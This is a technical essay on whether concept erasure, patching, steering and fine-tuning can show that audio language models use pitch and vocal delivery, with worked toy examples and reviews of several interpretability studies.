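Suppose the pitch of each slice is partly predictable from the slice before it. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the pitch of successive slices relative to the speaker's average, and suppose

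pₜ₊₁ = 0.9 pₜ + eₜ₊₁

where eₜ₊₁ is an unpredictable change, independent of everything before it. If the hidden state for slice t stores only eₜ₊₁, it has zero covariance with pₜ. LEACE leaves it alone, and no probe of that single state can predict pₜ. But attention can combine the states of all earlier slices, and a weighted sum of the changes rebuilds almost the whole pitch contour.

A real network is unlikely to store pitch so neatly, but speech encoders mix information from neighbouring slices, so the hidden state for one slice probably contains some information about the pitch of others. The researcher can test for this by giving the new probe a window of consecutive hidden states. If it recovers pitch information that a probe on single states misses, the researcher should also erase the pitch of neighbouring slices from each state.

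### Pitch that has become another feature

The network may have used pitch before the eraser removed it. Later layers could then use a feature derived from pitch, such as "sounds angry", instead of pitch itself. In Billa's experiment, the eraser started at layer 0 of the language model. The speech encoder had already processed the recording by then, so any features it had computed from pitch could pass through the eraser.

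LEACE would weaken, but not remove, an anger feature that correlates with pitch. To detect what remains, the researcher can train a new probe for emotion on the erased states, using recordings in which the words don't reveal the emotion. If the probe still succeeds, the researcher can then erase pitch inside the encoder as well and measure whether the probe gets worse.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) shows why it helps to measure intermediate features. Earlier researchers had traced how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues a numbered list, keeping only components whose effect on the final output was large enough. One of those components promoted the next item in a series, but their diagram showed no inputs to it. Mueller repeated the analysis, this time measuring effects on that component's activity, and found a chain of earlier features for particular numbers,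 then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. The original analysis had missed these features because it measured only effects on the final output.

Even if pitch affects the anger feature and the anger feature affects the answer, pitch may not affect the answer, so the researcher also has to measure how the early pitch erasure changes the answer. Mueller illustrates this with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him and ducks. The boulder made him duck, and ducking saved his life, but the boulder did not save his life, since he would have lived without it. Similarly, erasing pitch in a speech model could weaken the anger feature too little to change the answer, even though removing the feature entirely would change it.

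### Other cues that lead to the same answer

An angry speaker often talks louder, faster and at a higher pitch, in a harsher voice and with angrier words. If any one of these cues is enough for a model to answer "angry", removing pitch alone does not change the answer. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller argues that tests based on removing one component will systematically miss causes of this kind, because in such tests something is a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it.

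Hu and colleagues describe a case from neuroscience in which researchers briefly silenced a movement-planning area on one side of a mouse's brain. This disturbed the activity that predicted the mouse's next movement, but the activity quickly recovered. When they silenced the area on both sides, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Either side could maintain the plan, so silencing only one made that side look less important than it was.

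In the corresponding experiment on a speech model, the researcher erases pitch alone in one condition, timing and voice quality in another, and all three in a third. If erasing pitch alone doesn't reduce accuracy, but erasing all three reduces it more than erasing only timing and voice quality, the model can use pitch when the other cues are missing. Timing and voice quality are harder to label than pitch, so leakage is a bigger problem for them. Using recordings with the same words removes at least one alternative cue, the wording.

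A network can also store the same feature more than once. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) found that language models encode sentence structure redundantly. The study trained probes with dropout, which randomly blanks parts of the hidden state, to make them more likely to use every copy rather than just one. Edits guided by these probes showed that question-answering models used sentence structure, while edits guided by ordinary probes had not shown this. LEACE removes every linearly readable copy within the hidden states it edits, but not copies at other positions or layers.

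### Self-repair

Later layers may make up for the loss of pitch. McGrath and colleagues measured this kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter language model that completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They calculated how much each layer directly added to the score of the model's preferred next word. Then they replaced one attention layer's output with its output for a different prompt and recalculated every layer's contribution.

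When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and later feedforward layers that had been lowering the score lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score. Removing an attention layer that directly added 1.0 to the score would therefore lower the score by only about 0.3, which understates the layer's direct contribution.

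Rushing and Nanda found smaller and less regular compensation when they removed single attention heads. They calculated compensation as the expected fall in the score minus the actual fall. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the compensation is 0.3. For some individual words, the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

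They attribute possibly 30% of the repair to the normalisation step just before the output, which divides the hidden state by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the final hidden state smaller, so the step divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains, including other evidence for the right word. Erasing pitch could have the same effect if it shrinks the final hidden state.

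Ahmad and colleagues attribute apparent repair to components that oppose the signal all along, and they tested this explanation against the idea of a backup. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the true-or-false signal, and the researchers weakened that signal in steps. The later components' contributions changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that switches on after a loss would contribute nothing at first and then start to rise. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the contributions at other strengths with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91.

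The meaning of a small loss depends on which account is right. Suppose pitch adds 3 to the score for "sarcastic" and a later component always subtracts two-thirds of whatever pitch adds. The net contribution is 1, so erasing pitch lowers the score by 1. That drop understates pitch's direct contribution but correctly measures its net influence on the answer. Suppose instead that nothing is subtracted, but a backup adds 2 only when pitch is erased. Erasure again lowers the score by 1, but pitch was contributing the full 3 in the unmodified model, so the small loss understates how much the model used pitch.

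The straight lines are good evidence for standing opposition in the components that Ahmad and colleagues tested. But the study used one kind of question, and it tested components chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, so their results leave open whether models compensate for the loss of a single feature. A researcher could test this for pitch by erasing a quarter of it, then half, then all. A steady change in the answer's score would favour standing opposition, while a change that levels off or reverses would suggest a backup. Measuring each later layer's contribution before and after erasure would show where any compensation occurs.

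### Why a large loss does not prove use

An eraser can harm a model that ignores the erased feature, as INLP did to the classifiers that Kumar and colleagues tested. LEACE can do the same when the erased feature correlates with something the model needs. In a speech model, a large loss of accuracy after erasing pitch could therefore come from losing information about who is speaking.

Damage can also spread beyond the part being edited. Hu and colleagues cite experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region disrupted the birds' singing. When researchers permanently destroyed the same region, the birds sang poorly for a while and then recovered. The sudden silencing had apparently disturbed other regions that could work without the silenced one. A frozen network does not adapt to an edit, so erasure resembles the sudden silencing more than the permanent injury.

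Controls can rule out many of the other explanations. If the eraser was fitted on recordings where pitch is unrelated to the task label, and erasing pitch does far more harm than an equally large control edit but leaves word tasks intact, the model most likely uses pitch. Even then, the result doesn't show what the model uses pitch for. The later layers could be using it to detect sarcasm, to identify a character who is often sarcastic, or to tell where one phrase ends and the next begins.

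### Can erasure establish use at all?

Critics have challenged the inference in both directions. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) address the claim that a model cannot use a feature after linear erasure. Earlier work on amnesic probing had argued that this holds at least at the last layer, because the output layer is linear and so could not recover the feature. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that choosing the answer with the highest score is a nonlinear step, even though the scores themselves are computed linearly.

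Suppose the last hidden state is a pair of numbers (u, v), each +1 or −1. For high voices u and v are equal, and for low voices they are opposite, with both signs equally common. The average hidden state is (0, 0) for both kinds of voice, so LEACE changes nothing. The model has four possible answers, with scores u + v, v − u, −u − v and u − v, and picks the one with the highest score. That is always the first or third answer for a high voice and the second or fourth for a low one, so the answer reveals the pitch perfectly even though a linear probe can't predict it from the hidden state.

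Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on BERT's representations of biographies after removing gender with R-LACE. They trained a classifier to sort the biographies into invented groups that revealed as much as possible about gender. With four to eight groups, the group alone was enough to recover gender almost perfectly. A classifier for a task with seven emotions, such as MELD, could reveal an erased concept in the same way.

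If no linear classifier with a yes-or-no output can predict a two-class feature from the hidden state, then a linear choice between two answers provably can't reveal that feature. LEACE doesn't guarantee that no such classifier exists. Suppose one coordinate is +3 for a quarter of high voices and −1 for the rest, and −3 for a quarter of low voices and +1 for the rest. Both averages are zero, so LEACE leaves the coordinate unchanged. A model that answers "sarcastic" whenever the coordinate is positive would give that answer for 25% of high voices and 75% of low ones.

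Canby and colleagues reply to several earlier critics, including Kumar and colleagues, that the critics' experiments used models fine-tuned after erasure. A test for use keeps the model frozen, so it measures what the existing layers do, not what newly trained ones could learn to do. This is a fair answer to the claim that erasure experiments are worthless, since BERT's ordinary output layer isn't expected to sort biographies into groups designed to expose gender. But a null result still doesn't show that the model makes no use of the feature, because a frozen layer may already use a nonlinear trace of it, and most layers of a network are nonlinear.

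Canby and colleagues also object to erasure. They rate each method by the harmonic mean of its completeness and selectivity scores. INLP scored 0.46 and R-LACE 0.43 on BERT's last layer. AlterRep, which uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the hidden state towards the opposite value, scored 0.83. They suggest that the problem is removing a feature at all. An English sentence can have a singular or a plural subject, but no ordinary sentence has a subject without number, so erased hidden states correspond to no real input.

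Part of the gap probably comes from using probes trained only on unedited states. If such a probe gave every erased state a 90% probability of being singular, completeness would be only 0.2, even though a constant output contains no information about which subjects were singular. The comparison also leaves out LEACE, which did better than INLP in Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' control tests.

The objection about unreal inputs is weaker for pitch than for grammatical number. With its mean term, LEACE sets the linear reading of pitch to the average, and a real voice can have average pitch. But any nonlinear traces would still indicate the original pitch. No recording would produce that conflict, and later layers could respond to it unpredictably.

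These arguments weaken null results more than positive ones. Controls can make damage an unlikely explanation for a large loss, but no probe can rule out every form in which pitch might survive. A researcher can defend a claim about the linearly readable part of pitch, and can make a broader claim more plausible by testing alternatives one by one.

### What each pattern of results permits

The table assumes that the researcher chose an equivalence margin in advance. "Small" means that the whole confidence interval lies within it.

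| Result of erasing pitch | What the other measurements show | Permitted conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The interval extends beyond the margin and includes zero | Any | The test is too imprecise to support a conclusion |
| Small loss | The unmodified model does no better with the recording than with the transcript | This task can't reveal whether the model uses pitch |
| Small loss | A new linear probe can still read pitch | The eraser failed, so the result says little about use |
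| Small loss | Only a nonlinear probe, or one given several slices, can read pitch | The model does not need the linearly readable pitch in single hidden states for this accuracy |
| Small loss | Answers or probabilities change far more than under a control edit of the same size | The output depends on something the eraser removed, although accuracy hardly does |
| Small loss | A probe can still read emotion, and erasing pitch earlier weakens both that reading and the model's answers | The later layers can do without pitch because an earlier stage has already used it |
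| Small loss | Erasing pitch adds to the loss when other vocal cues are also gone | The model can use pitch, but other cues are enough on these recordings |
| Small loss | Later layers contribute more to the right answer after erasure | Accuracy may understate how much pitch normally contributes |
| Small loss | None of these checks finds an effect, and the same method lowers accuracy in a model known to need pitch | The model probably makes little or no use of pitch on this task |
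| Large loss | A control edit of the same size does as much harm | There is no evidence that pitch in particular matters |
| Large loss | Controls do little harm, word tasks are intact, and pitch was unrelated to the label in the fitting data | The model very probably uses pitch on this task, in a way still to be determined |

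## Checking the result with other tests of use

Erasure tests whether a model can perform a task without a feature, but it doesn't directly measure how the model responds to that feature on ordinary recordings. Researchers can check an erasure result by comparing the model's responses to recordings with the same words but different delivery, by patching a hidden state from one recording into another, or by adding the feature's direction to the hidden states.

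### Necessity, sufficiency and normal use

A feature is necessary for a task if removing it lowers performance. It is sufficient to change the output if changing that feature alone can do so. The network normally uses the feature if the output varies with it on ordinary recordings.

A simple model that labels sentences as questions or statements shows that one of these claims can be true while another is false. Let p be +1 when the pitch rises at the end and −1 when it falls, and let the model answer "question" whenever the score p − 5 is above zero. The score is always −4 or −6, so the model always answers "statement". Erasing pitch makes the score −5 and changes no answers, so pitch is not necessary. Adding 7 to p makes the model answer "question" every time, so pitch is sufficient if p is increased enough. On ordinary recordings, a rise in pitch increases the probability of "question"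 from 0.2% to 1.8% (if the score is the log-odds), but never changes the answer.

A feature can also be sufficient without being necessary when another cue leads to the same answer. Erasure tests whether the feature is necessary, while patching and adding a direction test whether it is sufficient. These two sufficiency tests are evidence of normal use only if the change stays within the range that real voices produce. Comparing unedited recordings tests normal use directly and involves no edit that could damage the model.

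### The same words with different delivery

Koduru and colleagues used recordings from Expresso, a collection in which four speakers read the same sentences in several styles. Qwen2-Audio named the style correctly only 19.7% of the time, although a probe could decode it at every layer of the language model.

Guessing among seven styles would score 14.3%, but a model that ignores the voice could do better. The reply categories include "neutral" but none specific to default or enunciated speech, so "neutral" presumably counted as correct for both. A model that always answered "neutral" would then score 28.6%, well above Qwen2-Audio's score.

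Accuracy is also a poor measure of use, because a model can respond to the voice and still choose the wrong label. When a speaker read a weather forecast sadly, Qwen2.5-Omni called the tone "sleepy", which fits the low energy of the voice but counted as an error. Koduru and colleagues therefore measured how strongly each model's answers depended on the words and on the style, whether or not the answers were right. They used normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 if one label gives no information about another and 1 if each determines the other. The leakage ratio is

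NMI(answer, words) / (NMI(answer, words) + NMI(answer, style))

A ratio near 1 means that the answers mostly follow the words, and a ratio near 0 means that they mostly follow the style.

| | Qwen2-Audio | Chroma-4B | Qwen2.5-Omni |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NMI with the words | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.140 |
| NMI with the style | 0.006 | 0.047 | 0.374 |
| Leakage ratio | 0.977 | 0.844 | 0.272 |
| Leakage ratio, sentences grouped into seven clusters | 0.787 | 0.318 | 0.020 |

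The ratio is biased towards 1 because the collection has far more sentences than styles. Koduru and colleagues checked this by grouping the sentences into seven clusters of similarly worded sentences. The models kept the same order, but Chroma-4B moved from mostly following the words to mostly following the style. Its classification as a "content-driven" model therefore depends on how finely the sentences are grouped. The clusters probably understate the influence of the words, since two sentences on one topic can express opposite emotions.

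Qwen2-Audio responds only slightly to style. A chi-squared test of whether its answers vary with style gave a statistic of 208, compared with about 60 expected if style made no difference. The model lost 18.0 points on emotion when Billa erased pitch and energy, but if its answers barely follow the voice normally, most of that loss probably came from damage caused by the erasure. The comparison isn't exact, because Billa used television dialogue and a different prompt.

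Koduru and colleagues attribute the gap between the two Qwen models to their training objectives. Qwen2-Audio learned only to produce text, so its training did little to reward following the voice. Qwen2.5-Omni also learned to generate speech, which rewards tracking delivery. This explanation is plausible because their encoders are nearly identical, but the models also differ in their connectors and language models. Chroma-4B generates speech too, yet it names the tone almost as poorly as Qwen2-Audio. Koduru and colleagues suggest that its training preserves style for voice cloning but not for text.

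They also retrained Qwen2-Audio's connector to make style easier to classify and the words harder to classify. The leakage ratio only rose from 0.977 to 0.979. They argue that a linear connector cannot separate style from words if the encoder mixes them. A simpler explanation is that style was already easy to classify, but the language model, which they left unchanged, had not learned to use it.

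### The same recording with two possible translations

In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that score translation quality. They kept the recording fixed and varied the text instead. In French, "I was tired" is translated with *fatigué* if the speaker is a man and *fatiguée* if the speaker is a woman, so the voice can indicate which translation is right even though the English words don't. A model that uses the speaker's gender should score the correct translation higher.

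A small neural network probe could accurately read the speaker's gender from two of the systems: a version of SpeechCOMET with a Whisper encoder, trained to predict human ratings, and Qwen2.5-Omni, prompted to give a score. SpeechCOMET scored the correct translation higher in only 51% to 53% of pairs, about what guessing would achieve. Qwen2.5-Omni gave identical scores to the translations in many pairs, and its scores for the other pairs showed no sensitivity to gender. Identical scores could hide a small preference, so comparing the probabilities behind the scores would be a more sensitive test.

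Züfle and colleagues then replaced each recording with a random one and measured how well the scores' ranking of translations agreed with human ratings. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, SpeechCOMET's agreement fell only from 17.8 to 15.4, while Qwen2.5-Omni's fell from 32.0 to 3.9. SpeechCOMET uses almost nothing in the recording, so gender is just one of many things it fails to use. Qwen2.5-Omni depends heavily on the recording, but apparently for the words spoken in it. Züfle and colleagues suggest that the training data contains too few examples in which the voice affects the quality of a translation.

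An erasure study could use the same check. If replacing the whole recording hardly changes a model's answers, a small effect from erasing pitch doesn't show that the model ignores pitch in particular. The results also show that a model's use of the voice depends on the task, since Qwen2.5-Omni responds to the voice when it describes tone but not when it rates translations.

### Readable in late layers but underused

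Peng and Nuchged compared the information in a model's late layers with its answers. At each layer, they applied the model's output weights to the hidden state from which it predicts its answer, then compared the resulting scores for words such as "question" and "statement". This technique, called the logit lens, needs no trained probe, so it shows whether the model's own output layer can read the information.

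In eight of the eleven combinations of model and recording set tested, the scores at the best late layer ranked the correct category well, with an AUC of at least 0.81. In seven of those eight, the recording helped the model much less than a written note describing the delivery. The exception was Audio Flamingo 3 on CREMA-D.

The other three combinations show that poor answers don't always mean a model is failing to use information it has. Phi-4-multimodal's encoder retained little information about the emotion in VESUS. A probe on the vectors passed to the language model did no better than a probe on an untrained version of the network. Li and colleagues likewise found that probes detected pain best in the encoder's first blocks and steadily worse in later layers.

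In DeSTA2.5-Audio, a linear probe separated questions from statements perfectly, although the model answered "statement" for every recording. The model may resemble the simple one with the score p − 5, in which pitch affects the score but never moves it past the threshold. Jo and colleagues found that retraining only the output weights for the answer letters greatly improved accuracy, which also suggests that the failure can occur at the last step. The evidence that late layers retain intonation is weaker for the other three models. Their probes recovered only 0.23 to 0.41 bits of the one bit needed to tell questions from statements, and the confidence interval for Audio Flamingo 3 included zero.

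### Patching a hidden state from another recording

Patching tests whether a difference between two hidden states, such as those for a sincere and a sarcastic reading of the same sentence, is enough to change the output.

1. Run the model on the sincere recording and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on the sarcastic recording with the same prompt.
3. At a chosen layer and position, replace the hidden state with the saved one.
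4. Let the model finish, and compare its answer scores with those from the two unedited runs.

Unlike LEACE, patching transfers nonlinear information and needs no labelled data for fitting. But it transfers everything that differs between the two states, so it can't isolate pitch. Two readings also usually differ in length, which makes it hard to match their audio positions. Patching the positions of the written prompt is easier because they are the same in both runs.

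Using recordings from VESUS, Peng and Nuchged patched the hidden state from which each model predicts its answer. Replacing a sad recording's state with one from a happy recording of the same sentence raised the log-odds of "happy" over "sad" in all four models, and the reverse swap lowered them by about as much. The shifts were around 0.5 in Phi-4-multimodal and more than 3 in Audio Flamingo 3 and DeSTA2.5-Audio.

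These edits came late in the network, for example at layer 26 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni. Patching this position at the last layer would reproduce the other recording's answer scores, so a late patch mostly confirms that the two recordings already led to different scores. This is good evidence that delivery affects the output in normal operation, even when the answer stays the same, but it gives little evidence of how.

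As a control, Peng and Nuchged patched the same position at layer 1, which had almost no effect. This control is weak because that position has probably received little information from the audio by layer 1, so the two states would be nearly identical. Patching in a state from a different speaker with the same emotion would better measure how much any swap disturbs the output.

A researcher who has already fitted LEACE can make a narrower patch. If x_A and x_B are hidden states from recordings A and B, s holds the covariances with pitch and w holds the probe's weights, the edited state is

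x_B + s · (w·(x_A − x_B)) / (w·s)

This patch gives B the pitch that a linear probe would read from A and leaves unchanged everything that LEACE would keep. If the patch changes the model's answers but erasing pitch does not reduce accuracy, the model may be using pitch but able to rely on other cues when pitch is erased.

### Tracing the route from audio to answer

Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, used patching to find where audio information reaches the answer. They ran each question once with the recording and once with silence, then copied hidden states from the run with the recording into the silent run. Their measure was

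recovery = (patched − silent) / (recording − silent)

where each term is the probability of the correct answer. If the probability is 0.9 with the recording, 0.5 with silence and 0.8 after patching, recovery is 75%.

In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, copying the states at all text positions in one layer recovered almost nothing before about layer 18. In two DeSTA models, recovery rose gradually and levelled off after about layer 15, while in Voxtral it peaked earlier. Copying the state at the position where the model predicts its answer had the strongest effect. For some questions, copying the states at the words naming the possible answers also had an effect in the middle layers, perhaps because these words cause the model to search the audio for matching information.

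Chen and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly with the recording and wrongly with silence. Their results therefore show how audio information moves through the model when the model uses it, but not how often the model uses it. Silence also removes the words, so some of the recovery on emotion questions may come from what the speaker said. After a patch in an early layer, later layers can still read the silent audio positions, which could make the information seem to arrive later than it does.

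By layer 15, the DeSTA models have probably moved much of the information they need to the text positions, so an eraser that edits only the audio positions of later layers cannot remove it there.

### When readability and effect come apart

A feature can affect a network's output at a point where a linear probe reads it poorly, and can have no effect where a probe reads it well. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found both cases in a vision transformer they had trained to count black shapes, which it did with 100% accuracy. The network has a vector for each image patch and a summary vector from which it predicts the count.

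In the middle layers, a linear probe predicted the count poorly from the vectors of patches that contained shapes. But when Huang and Chang copied one of these vectors from an image with two shapes into an image with one, the network's answer changed from 1 to 2, even though both images had the same shape in that place. In the final layers, probe accuracy for these vectors rose above 90%, but copying them no longer changed the answer.

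A probe could predict the count from the summary vector with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but replacing the vector changed the answer only when the replacement was made in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that earlier replacements did not last because attention was still writing information from the image patches into the vector.

An erasure experiment on this network could easily mislead. A linear eraser would remove little from the shape vectors in the middle layers, where they affect the answer, but much more in the final layers, where they don't. Erasing the count from the summary vector in a middle layer might also have no effect, because later layers would write it back. A null result from a single layer or position is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information. The study covers one small network and 20 pairs of images, so it doesn't show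 how often linear erasure and actual use differ in this way in speech models.

### Adding a feature direction

To add a feature, a researcher takes the difference between the average hidden states of two classes, d = μ₁ − μ₀, and adds αd to the hidden state while the model runs. If class 1 is angry speech and class 0 is neutral speech, α = 1 moves the average neutral state to the average angry one. Larger values move the state by more than the difference between the two averages.

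Peng and Nuchged did this at one late layer, again at the position from which the model predicts its answer. The answer scores moved in the predicted direction in all 18 combinations of a model and a two-way contrast that they tested. With no edit, Qwen2.5-Omni labeled 37% of the angry CREMA-D recordings as angry when the alternative was neutral. This rose to 76% with α = 1 and 100% with α = 2.

A model that calls every recording angry also scores 100% on angry recordings, so that score alone doesn't show that the model can tell the classes apart. Strong pushes also made some models misclassify recordings from the other class. Peng and Nuchged therefore describe the effect as a bias towards one answer rather than a selective repair. The edit adds the same vector to every state, so it gives the model no new information about which recordings are angry. A modest push could still raise overall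 accuracy if the model's threshold was badly placed. Reporting recall for both classes at each value of α would show whether this happens.

Since the sentences were matched, the difference between the averages must come mainly from the delivery. But this late in the network, that difference may represent a partly formed answer more than the sound of the voice. If so, the test shows that the later layers respond to a push towards "angry", but not that pitch normally provides that push.

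A failed push isn't conclusive either. On IViE, DeSTA2.5-Audio still answered "statement" for every question with α = 8. Patching in a whole state from a question moved the model's log-odds by more than 7, while each unit of α moved them by about 0.3. The average difference evidently misses much of what matters in individual states. Peng and Nuchged succeeded by changing only a small set of components chosen for their influence on the answer. They found these components with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few components from a large set.

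Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, used a sparse autoencoder to compare the components that influence a probe with those that influence the model. They studied the text model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it judged statements true or false after being told to lie. Only 12 of the 100 components that a truth probe weighted most heavily were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive.

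Removing components that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on the number removed. Removing components that mattered only to the probe changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The changes were again lopsided. In one test, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and 4 went the other way. The probe's weights alone are therefore a poor guide to which direction to add or remove. This problem affects LEACE less because it doesn't subtract along the probe's weights.

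### Training a model to use the voice

Fine-tuning can show whether a model that ignores the voice could learn to use the information it retains. Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, trained small additions to Ultravox's language model to name the six emotions in CREMA-D. The model's accuracy on held-out recordings rose from 17.3% to 61.8%, while the accuracy of a linear probe for emotion at the last layer rose only from 55.7% to 63.2%. The encoder and connector stayed the same, so the language model had already been receiving usable information about emotion. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning gives better evidence for the role of training than comparing two different models, because most of the network is unchanged.

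Guessing among six emotions would score about 17%, and the words in CREMA-D give little help, so the score before training suggests that the unmodified Ultravox gained almost nothing from the voice. This agrees with Billa's conclusion from the small erasure losses on emotion and sarcasm, and is stronger evidence because no edit could have damaged the model. The voice could still have changed the model's probabilities without changing its answers, and part of the gain from training may come from learning the answer format.

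Billa argues that a language model trained mainly on text treats unfamiliar variation in the audio vectors as noise. To test this, Billa removed the directions in which text vectors vary less than half as much as the connector's output does. In Ultravox, removing 11 of these directions, which held 63.6% of the output's variance, lowered the prediction loss by 1.4%, while removing 11 random directions raised it by 0.3%. In Qwen2-Audio, removing five directions with 97.6% of the variance lowered the loss by 0.1%. The models can evidently predict text without this variation, but a general prediction loss is weak evidence of whether they use the voice to judge emotion.

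The Ultravox result is hard to reconcile with the drop of 13 to 20 points on word tasks when pitch and energy were erased from the same model. Pitch and energy may lie mostly outside the 11 directions. Alternatively, editing nine layers, including the positions where the model writes its answer, may have done damage that a single edit at the connector avoids. Running both edits on the same tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

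The fine-tuned Ultravox would make a good positive control for an eraser, because it has the same encoder and connector as the original and must rely on the voice for most of its accuracy on CREMA-D. The researcher would fit new erasers to it, because fine-tuning changes the hidden states.
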